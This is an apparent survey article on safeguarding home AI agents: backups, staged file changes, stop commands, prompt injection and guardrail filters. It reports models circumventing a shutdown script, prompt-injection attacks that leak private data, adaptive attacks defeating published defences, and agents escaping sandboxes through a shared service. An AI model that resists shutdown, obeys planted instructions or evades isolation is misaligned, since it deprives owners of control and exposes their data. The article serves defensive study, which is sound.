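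DeltaBox saves both files and running programs in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2. Dong and colleagues designed it for training and for agents that try many alternatives, both of which involve constant rollbacks. That speed would matter little to a hobbyist who rolls back once a week.

Commits, worktrees and snapshots usually sit on the disk the agent is working on, so a command that erases the disk destroys them too. A backup drive that is always plugged in has the same weakness, and a synchronised folder copies deletions too. Some services keep deleted files for a while, which is probably how Davidov got his family photographs back, but depending on that is risky.

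Backups are safer if the agent doesn't have permission to delete them. For example, a second computer can log in each night and collect the files, or a storage service can issue a key that can add files but not erase them. Several dated versions are better than one, because users noticed the damage only later in about 10% of the reports where the time of discovery was known. The owner should also practise restoring a file before an accident happens.

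Among reports that indicated whether recovery was possible, recovery was easy in 31% and difficult in 29%. In the other 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost. People who quickly restored everything had less reason to post about it, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

### Holding changes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user has reviewed them. If the agent deletes a folder of notes, the folder disappears from the agent's view, but the original stays on the disk. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can spot a mistake and return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, only the user can accept or discard the changes.

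Staging can't undo a read, such as when an agent reads a password, so by default YoloFS prompts the user for approval before a command opens files outside the project folder. The prompt shows the file rather than the command, and the user can save the answer as a rule for that location.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about it in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script removed the source folder. Those changes were still in the staging area, where a user could have rejected them, but the test had no human reviewers, so it didn't measure how often users would.

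On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed the user's attention less than half as often. YoloFS runs only on Linux, so an agent running directly on a Mac mini can't use it.

Other transactional sandboxes, which keep either all of a command's effects or none, miss different kinds of damage. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a prototype that copies the working folder before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. In a small test, it restored the folder after all 20 failures. It can therefore undo a half-finished installation, but a command that deletes the wrong notes usually runs without an error, and the prototype then discards the copy. Copying a 250-megabyte folder added 1.8 seconds to an installation that normally took 4.7, an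 increase of 39%, not the 14.5% the paper gives.

Changes outside the computer are harder to reverse. *Atomix* (2026) uses the example of an agent booking a holiday. The agent can get a refund on the flight and can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. The most a system can do is delay the email until everything else is settled. A hobbyist can do this by letting the agent write drafts but not send them.

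The owner can sometimes reverse a payment, but a refund depends on the recipient or the bank. The owner can take down published data, but strangers may already have copied it. Changing a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it.

### Time limits and stop commands

An agent that gets stuck may repeat a failing command for hours. A budget of 50 tool calls, 30 minutes or $2 ends the run without anyone watching. But a budget doesn't prevent a single destructive command, and if it runs out while the agent is reorganising notes, it can leave them split between the old folders and the new. Budgets therefore work best with a commit or snapshot to return to.

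A stop command may also fail to stop everything. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. It did not test finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In four, an action that ran past its time limit could still take effect.

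Approval prompts had a similar problem. All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action let another action from the same step go ahead while the user was still deciding, so rejecting the step came too late to stop that other action. When Khan gave real models tasks designed to expose the problem, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It didn't occur on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time, so it may be rare in everyday use. Khan's fix sends every action through a separate program that can hold or refuse it. This prevented all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond per change.

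Hobbyists can test their agent's stop button in a minute. They can ask the agent to run a script that waits ten seconds and then creates a file, press stop after five seconds, and see whether the file appears.

### Pulling the plug

*Be the Heart, Respect the Bark* recommends a computer at home over a rented server partly because the owner can pull the power cable. Cutting the power is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model or the harness. But it works only if somebody notices the problem in time and can reach the machine, as Summer Yue did when she ran to hers.

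*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt dangerous systems, warns that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. For a hobbyist, a job the agent started on a rented server could keep running, or a thief could keep using a copied key. A scheduled task may also start again when the computer restarts. After the stop, the OpenClaw guide's emergency plan therefore has the owner replace every key the agent had, read the logs, look for scheduled tasks it may have left behind, and restore a backup if the extent of the damage is unclear.

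Even an obvious stop button may go unused. Perez describes a February 2026 accident near Boston in which a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI of all kinds, not just home agents. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents.

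Researchers also study whether an agent would leave its off-switch alone. An agent that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid whatever leads to an interruption if people keep interrupting it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that some learning methods don't have this problem in the long run, and that others can be modified to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered an agent that wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Let $U$ be the value to the owner of some action, which may be negative. If the agent acts, it expects $E[U]$, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for an owner who always decides correctly, it expects

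$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that deleting some notes is worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Deleting them at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner would prevent the bad deletion.

The result depends on the owner deciding well. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If the owner approves that share of bad deletions and all of the good ones, the value of waiting falls to about 4.5. If the owner also refuses more than about 7% of the good deletions, the value drops below 4, and the agent would estimate that it serves the owner better by not asking. Careless approval therefore weakens both the approval prompts and this argument for deference.

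Other theoretical results are less reassuring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under certain assumptions, the agent will prevent the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button, so the theorem might not apply to an agent trained to object to tampering.

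These results concern idealised agents, so experiments on language models are more relevant to hobbyists. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

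A Google DeepMind team later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once they were told exactly how to allow it. Thorstad concludes that the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophic risk, since it involved one harmless task and the problem occurred mainly in one model. The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish the work they had been given.

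That explanation is less reassuring for someone running an agent at home, because an agent is usually in the middle of a task when its owner wants to stop it. The experiments suggest putting a plain sentence in the rules file, such as "If I tell you to stop, stop at once, even if the task is unfinished," but not relying on it. The models could avoid the shutdown because it was a script they could edit. An agent can't edit a power switch, and it usually can't prevent its owner from shutting down its virtual machine from outside.

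### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted, which is the theory behind many of these home practices. One reason for doing so is that researchers spent years trying to train image classifiers to resist manipulation, and attackers kept finding ways around the training. The same has happened with language models.

The paper lists five principles for keeping an untrusted model in check. Home setups follow some of them more closely than others.

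| Principle | Closest home practice | Where it usually falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the access a task needs | Separate accounts, mounted folders, narrow keys | The same access stays open for every task |
| Check every request | Hooks and network allowlists | Some actions bypass the check |
| Protect the checks from tampering | Settings under another account | Many owners leave them where the agent can edit them |
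| Control where information goes | Network allowlists | Anything the agent can read can go to any permitted address |
| Plan for human error | Reviewing plans, "never" rules | One person writes the rules, approves the exceptions and gets tired |

The largest gap is in the fourth row. The paper examines eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code, and finds that all of them broke the principle about where information goes. In six, the agent also had more access than it needed.

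In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) show what closing this gap would involve. Their system, GAAP, keeps private details in a store outside the agent. To check in for a flight, the agent writes a plan that refers to the traveller's "date of birth" without containing the date. GAAP fills in the value, tracks where it goes, and gets the user's approval before sending it to a new recipient. It also records what each company has received, in case that company's replies contain it. In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data, and the rate of completed tasks fell by up to 10%. But it works with tools that have clearly defined functions, not with a coding agent that writes its own shell commands.

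The position paper defends isolation against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will break out of any container. It argues that in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident the principle was sound but the isolation was incomplete, because the agents got out through a shared service that their sandboxes were allowed to use. This is a fair account of one incident, but the argument would be hard to disprove, since almost any escape can be blamed afterwards on a missing check. It also offers hobbyists little reassurance, because if OpenAI overlooked such an opening, somebody setting up a container on a weekend could easily do the same.

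The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to turn an ordinary request into exact rules. This is easier for hobbyists when the agent's job is narrow. An agent that only sorts notes needs access to one folder and one network address, so its owner can write the policy in two lines. An assistant that reads email, searches the web and answers messages needs broad access, so no equally short list of permissions would keep it both useful and contained.

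## The lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (June 2025) gives a short test for agents with broad access, such as an assistant that handles its owner's email. The owner checks whether the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that a thief could use to steal the data. If it has all three, the owner removes one.

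### The argument

Willison's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's.
2. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three capabilities can therefore make it fetch private data and send it out.
3. Nobody knows how to stop this every time by filtering the text or warning the model.
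4. The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

He wrote the rule for people who combine tools themselves. A company can close a leak in its own product, but it can't control what users connect to that product. Connecting tools has become easy with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from many sources.

### Whether models know who is speaking

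Developers label each piece of text an agent reads with a role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train models to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They put the same passages of web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

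They then gave the models text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. The style outweighed the label in three of the models, where the classifier put the probability that the text came from the user at 79% to 88%, and from a tool at under 20%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

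The premise holds even if models resist some tricks. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, but a less familiar attack succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. The researchers think models resist familiar attacks largely because they have memorised what they look like. A model with that kind of resistance could score very well on a benchmark and still fail against a new attack.

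Defences outside the model have had the same trouble. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In a contest with prize money, 500 people defeated all 12. The study covered attempts to make a model break its own rules as well as prompt injection, and it predates the 2026 models.

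### From three capabilities to a leak

Plenty of evidence shows that agents with all three capabilities can leak private data. Willison's June 2025 post lists 17 products and features, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which people had found this kind of vulnerability since April 2023. In one case from May 2025, two researchers planted text in a public GitHub project, and an agent that read it published the names of its user's private projects. GitHub's official MCP connector alone had given the agent all three capabilities.

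Most of these cases were researchers' demonstrations, and the companies usually fixed the flaws by blocking the way data was sent out. Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this" (quoted in his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). The cases show that this kind of theft is possible, but not how often criminals try it on people's home assistants.

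### Taking each capability away

Suppose someone asks their assistant, "When does my sister's flight land? Look up the trains from the airport and send her the times." The assistant searches the mailbox, opens a few web pages and sends a message.

Two of its three tools provide more than one of the three capabilities. The mailbox contains private data, and anyone who knows the address can use it to put text in front of the assistant. Web search brings in strangers' text and can also send data out in a search query or a web address. Removing only the messaging tool therefore leaves a way to send data out, and removing only web search leaves an assistant that still reads mail from strangers.

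| Capability removed | What the owner changes | Protection gained | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Gives the assistant an empty account and types in the flight number | There is no mailbox to steal, though anything the owner types can still leak | It can't find the flight or the sister's address in old mail |
| Untrusted text | Admits mail only from a few known senders and turns off the web | Strangers can't plant instructions unless a known sender forwards them or loses control of an account | No train times, and no mail from airlines, shops or new acquaintances |
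| A way to send data out | Lets the assistant write drafts but not send them, and limits it to saved copies of web pages | A planted instruction may still mislead the model, but the data stays inside | The owner has to press send, and the train times may be out of date |

The last option is the most attractive for this assistant. Without the mailbox it has little purpose, and if it reads email only from known senders, it will miss the airline's message. Willison also thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

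Drafts protect the owner only if somebody checks them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a similar email and calendar assistant. They expect reviewing to take little effort on a desktop computer but to be much harder through a voice interface. They warn that even a careful user could miss data hidden in a message. Still, the owner has only one message to check and can see its recipient.

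Blocking every other way to send data out is hard. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier results, but in July 2026 a researcher showed that it could still leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then tightened the limits. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork through an address on Cowork's allowlist. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to its own user, but researchers showed that even this could leak files.

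The owner could also split the job into two sessions. One looks up the trains without access to the mailbox, and the other reads the mail and drafts the message without access to the network. Even if a web page had planted an instruction in the train times, the session with the mailbox couldn't send anything out. But any memory file the assistant keeps can carry a stranger's text into a later session that does have network access, so the owner should treat the memory as untrusted too.

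### Harm without a leak

An attacker may want to do something other than steal data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make an email assistant delete an urgent message or move it to a folder its owner rarely opens. It could also make the assistant write to a colleague in the owner's name and ask them to approve something dangerous. Deleting a message sends nothing out, so an assistant that can't communicate with the outside would pass Willison's test and could still lose the owner's mail. In November 2025 Willison acknowledged that his rule covers only data theft, and that prompt injection can do "even nastier" things.

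He made this concession while praising Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which covers more ground. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes deleting a file or moving an email, so an assistant that reads strangers' mail in a private mailbox and can delete messages has all three properties, even if it can't send anything. Meta would require a human's approval or some other reliable check before the assistant acted. An agent may also switch configurations partway through a session, for example by browsing the web and then giving up outside communication before it opens private systems.

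Neither rule deals much with mistakes. No attacker was involved when Claude Cowork deleted the Davidovs' photographs. Mistakes can also leak data. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) includes the trifecta in its threat model and notes that an agent with all three capabilities can do harm while following its task. Removing the agent's route to public websites would have prevented the mistake with the report, which untrusted text did not cause.

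The rules can also fail when an owner applies them to each agent separately. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays a firm's bills. One agent reads suppliers' email but can't make payments, and another makes payments but can't read email. Other agents can still pass text from the first to the second, so a supplier's message may influence a payment even though every agent obeys the Rule of Two. A hobbyist who gives one agent access to the mailbox and another access to the web has the same problem if the two can exchange messages freely.

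Narrow permissions still help. Alhindi gave each agent only the tools it needed and had the operating system's kernel enforce the limits. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7% without significantly reducing the number of tasks completed.

### Who influenced whom

The main ideas passed back and forth between blogs and research. Willison helped establish the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and in April 2023 he proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds the sister's address in an email, software stores it under a label such as ADDRESS. The privileged model can then order a message to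 ADDRESS without seeing the address itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design and built a system called CaMeL to correct it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the quarantined model still reads the email, so a planted instruction could make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the private information to that address, even though it never read the planted instruction.

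In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before anyone reads the email. For the sister's message, it might look like this:

```
email   = get_latest_email()                     # untrusted
address = quarantined_model("find the address", email)

# came from email, so untrusted
send_message(to = address, text = train_times)   # needs a trusted recipient
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Because `address` came from an email, the interpreter sends the message only if the owner's policy already allows that recipient. Otherwise, it can prompt the owner for approval.

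CaMeL lets the agent keep all three capabilities but controls how data moves between them. Willison's rule is therefore stricter than necessary, because an agent can safely hold private data and send messages as long as untrusted text can't decide what is sent or to whom. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and every unfamiliar recipient means another request for approval, which a tired user may grant. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

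*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can check where the data in that message came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of a Python-like language, which makes it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected CaMeL's approach and five others into a list of design patterns. All six follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The patterns differ in how much the agent can still do:

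- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan then execute:** The model fixes its sequence of actions before it reads untrusted text. A planted instruction can't add a step, but it can change the contents of a message.
- **Map-reduce:** Separate models each read one document and return a tightly restricted answer, which another part of the system combines.
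- **Dual LLM:** This is Willison's pattern from 2023.
- **Code then execute:** The model writes a program that handles the untrusted data, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** The system removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the original request, before the next step.

Map-reduce would suit the agent that sorts a notes folder. A model reads each note and may answer only with the name of an existing folder, and software then moves the note. If a saved web page contains a planted instruction, it can at most get that page misfiled. However, the owner would have to build this agent, because general-purpose coding agents don't work this way. Willison complained that both papers were useful to people who write applications but no help to those who only combine existing tools.

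Both papers appeared before Willison's June post on the trifecta, so neither took its ideas from it. In a post about the design-patterns paper, Willison (2025) was pleased that it cited his 2023 proposal. He added that an attacker who gets text into a model should be assumed to control everything it does next. He published the trifecta post three days later, but had first used the term in May, when writing about the GitHub leak. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two people who found that leak, also co-wrote the design-patterns paper.

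| Date | Development | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's Chromium project adopts a "Rule Of 2" for browser code | Willison learned of the resemblance in August 2025 |
| April 2023 | Willison's dual-LLM pattern | Extends his writing on prompt injection |
| By April 2025 | CaMeL | Cites the dual-LLM pattern and corrects it |
| May and June 2025 | Willison names the lethal trifecta and then sets out the rule | Follows his posts on CaMeL and the design patterns |
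| June 2025 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design patterns | Cite Willison's work from 2022 and 2023 |
| October 2025 | Meta's Rule of Two | Credits both Chromium and the trifecta |

Researchers now routinely refer to the trifecta. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) credits Willison with the term and describes OpenClaw as having all three capabilities. It presents the danger as structural, meaning that better prompts can't remove it entirely. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) lists the trifecta among its limitations, because its system for controlling groups of agents doesn't prevent it in general.

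### Products that close the way out

In February 2026 OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits how ChatGPT can contact the outside world. Organisations got it first, followed by personal accounts from June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode disables features "deterministically", meaning that the software switches them off without a model deciding whether a request looks suspicious. The announcement doesn't mention Willison, so it is unclear whether his rule influenced the design.

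Lockdown Mode users lose features in exchange for safety, the same trade the mail assistant's owner faced. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It also can't use deep research or agent mode, or download files for analysis. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections.

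The user can still upload files, and instructions planted in them can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent every leak, since connected apps or new techniques may still let data out. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so hobbyists who use that agent still have to restrict the network themselves.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it blocks a way to send data out without relying on a model's judgement. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI has changed how it describes prompt injection. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's FAQ that described it as "not currently a major risk". The help page now calls it a known security risk.

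### Zero of 720

Two months after Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, Anthropic published results that seemed to make such restrictions less necessary. It had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. The firm wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times against each model. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

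| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 against each |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described a kind of attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He has long held that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

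The bypass figure shows that auto mode contributed very little to the result. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted almost every attack before the second model became involved. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the second model more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The second model missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

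Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models being tested. The newer models are therefore in the same position as the 12 defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero until someone tried to break them specifically. The comparison with Codex has problems too, because the test left out both companies' built-in browser protections and OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published.

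Even the attacks in the test could sometimes succeed, though none did. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). But the ten runs of each scenario are likely to turn out alike, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4%.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a stranger's instructions. The report therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that an attacker may not need prompt injection. Willison concluded that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

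### What a lower attack rate changes

Suppose each malicious message has a chance $p$ of making an assistant leak data, and the assistant reads $n$ such messages in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 50 malicious messages, the chance of a leak is about 5%. A rate of 0.1% would produce no successes in 720 attempts about half the time, so the Trajectory Labs test can't rule it out. If an attacker found a method that worked 10% of the time against the same assistant, the chance of a leak would exceed 99%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how hard an attacker tries, which a test with ready-made attacks doesn't measure.

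A hobbyist's notes can leak even if nobody would go to that trouble for them alone, because an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Someone who sent one message to 100,000 assistants, with the same 0.1% chance of success on each, could expect about 100 of them to leak data.

Willison's standard is right for a bank, where one successful attack can justify months of an attacker's work, but it is too strict for some home agents. A hobbyist whose agent reads public web pages and a folder of recipes might sensibly accept a 1% risk, because a leak would do almost no harm. The harm could be much greater if the agent reads a mailbox, which usually receives password-reset links for the owner's other accounts. A single leak could give an attacker access to all of them.

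The falling attack rates make breaking the rule less risky, but they don't refute the argument behind it. Meta's version of the rule applies only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Showing that they can would require independent attackers to fail even with plenty of time to adapt to the exact model and harness. Owners could then start to relax the rule, even for their email. Until then, they can let the assistant write drafts but press send themselves, which takes a few seconds per message.

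## Guardrail libraries and second models that review the first

Owners who don't want to read all of their agent's drafts can have software check them first. A guardrail library screens text with fixed patterns and small trained models, and a second language model can review what the first one planned or wrote. Both take minutes to set up, and users tend to trust them more than the evidence supports.

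### From text to verdict

A guardrail library checks a piece of text and returns a verdict. The example program in Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* passes in the sentence "All smiles from me!" and gets back a result marked valid or not valid.

One or more scanners produce that verdict. Some compare the text with patterns, such as the format of an API key or a credit card number. Others run a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples of, say, prompt injection and ordinary text. The classifier scores the text, and the library blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

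LLM Guard has 15 scanners for a model's input and 20 for its output, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Some edit the text instead of blocking it. If a message contains a name and a card number, one scanner replaces them with placeholders before the model receives the message, and another restores the originals in the reply.

### Four libraries and their makers

| Library | Built by | What it inspects | Status |
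|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | A San Francisco start-up of the same name | Text going into and out of a model, for problems such as toxic language, personal data and invented facts | The legal AI company Harvey bought the start-up in September 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Conversations, with support for tool calls since version 0.17.0 | In active development |
| LLM Guard | Protect AI | Prompts and replies, for prompt injection, leaked keys, personal data and more | Archived in July 2026 |
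| LlamaFirewall | Meta | Prompts, an agent's reasoning and the code it writes | Released in 2025, current status unclear |

All four began in companies. According to Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, one of the tool's creators said the goal was to make it easier for companies to adopt language models safely. Hobbyists can use the libraries because the code is open source, but it is hard to tell how many do. One sign of individual interest is *llm-guardrails-maintained*, a copy of LLM Guard that a single developer publishes on PyPI and promises to actively maintain.

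Maintenance matters more for a filter than for most software. Ben points out in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that a scanner nobody updates can't recognise new API key formats, and that its injection classifier will never learn newer attacks. Ben's company sells a competing product, but the point holds. Protect AI's new owner, Palo Alto Networks, has other priorities. The package still installs normally, so a hobbyist following an old tutorial could easily miss that development has stopped.

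Guardrails AI is harder to judge. Harvey (2026) announced that the founders and their team would join its engineering organisation. The last release before the sale listed in AppSec Santa's *Guardrails AI* is from March 2026, and AI Engineer reports that Guardrails AI set 25 August as the last day for installing scanners from its online hub. Snyk's *guardrails-ai* warns that somebody once published compromised versions of the package. A guardrail library handles all the text it screens, including private data, so a tampered copy could do more harm than using none.

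### Why chat filters miss harmful tool calls

NVIDIA describes NeMo Guardrails as a toolkit for "conversational applications", and most of LLM Guard's scanners also suit chatbots. They look for insults, banned topics or competitors' names. An agent's call to delete a folder contains none of these. Whether the deletion is harmful depends on what the owner asked for and whether another copy exists, and neither fact appears in the text of the call.

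Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, give the example of an agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks a rule about agents but fits none of the usual categories of unsafe content or cyberattack. They tested nine off-the-shelf guard models on a collection with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe samples, and the models sorted 45% to 77% of them correctly. Further training on similar samples raised accuracy to between 87% and 89%. Only about a tenth of the test samples involved agents, so these scores mainly measure how well the models handle chat, and accuracy on tool calls alone could be quite different.

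Some scanners are still useful for an agent if the owner puts them in the right place. A prompt-injection scanner can check a web page before the model reads it, and a secrets scanner can check an outgoing message for keys. But Ben notes that a library runs only where a programmer calls it. If the owner scans the chat window but forgets the agent's web tool, the scanner won't check the route a stranger would use.

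### Ten harmful calls in ten thousand

Suppose a filter does work on tool calls. It detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a few months an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of which are harmful. On average, the filter produces these results:

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |

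The chance that a flagged call is really harmful is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{9.5}{109.4} \approx 8.7\%.$$

About 11 of every 12 alarms are false, even though the filter classifies about 99% of calls correctly. Harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the small share that the filter wrongly flags still outnumbers the harmful calls it catches.

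If the filter blocks every call it flags, the agent loses about 100 harmless calls and nearly all the harmful ones, which the owner may find acceptable. If it asks the owner about each one instead, the owner soon learns that most of its alarms are false. An owner who refused calls at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's testers would stop only one or two of the ten harmful calls.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half the alarms were real. Even the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for auto mode would mean about four false alarms for each real one. An easier improvement is to run the filter on fewer calls. If all 10 harmful calls are among the 500 that delete something or send something out, and the filter checks only those, it raises about 5 false alarms for the same 9.5 detections, so about two thirds of its alarms are real. In practice the gain would probably be smaller,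 because a harmless deletion is easier to mistake for a harmful call than a harmless file listing is.

### Attackers who adapt

The 95% in this example applies to the attacks in a test set, and attackers who adapt may succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison summarised, found this when it examined 12 published defences. It appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security conference. The defences included filters of the kind that guardrail libraries contain, one of which was Protect AI's own injection detector.

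Newer studies have mostly found the same. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's replies and changes its approach each round. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, so these defenders would have looked almost perfect in a test that allowed one attempt per attack. Intelligibberish's *Every LLM Self-Defense Eventually Broke* (2026) summarises an April 2026 paper that ran 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but fixed filtering of the output did not.

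That result gives some support to the simplest scanners in a guardrail library, which compare outgoing text with a list, but it is less clear how far it extends. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested fixed rules enforced outside the model. The findings were consistent with such rules being harder to beat than detection, but did not establish it.

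### Asking another company's model

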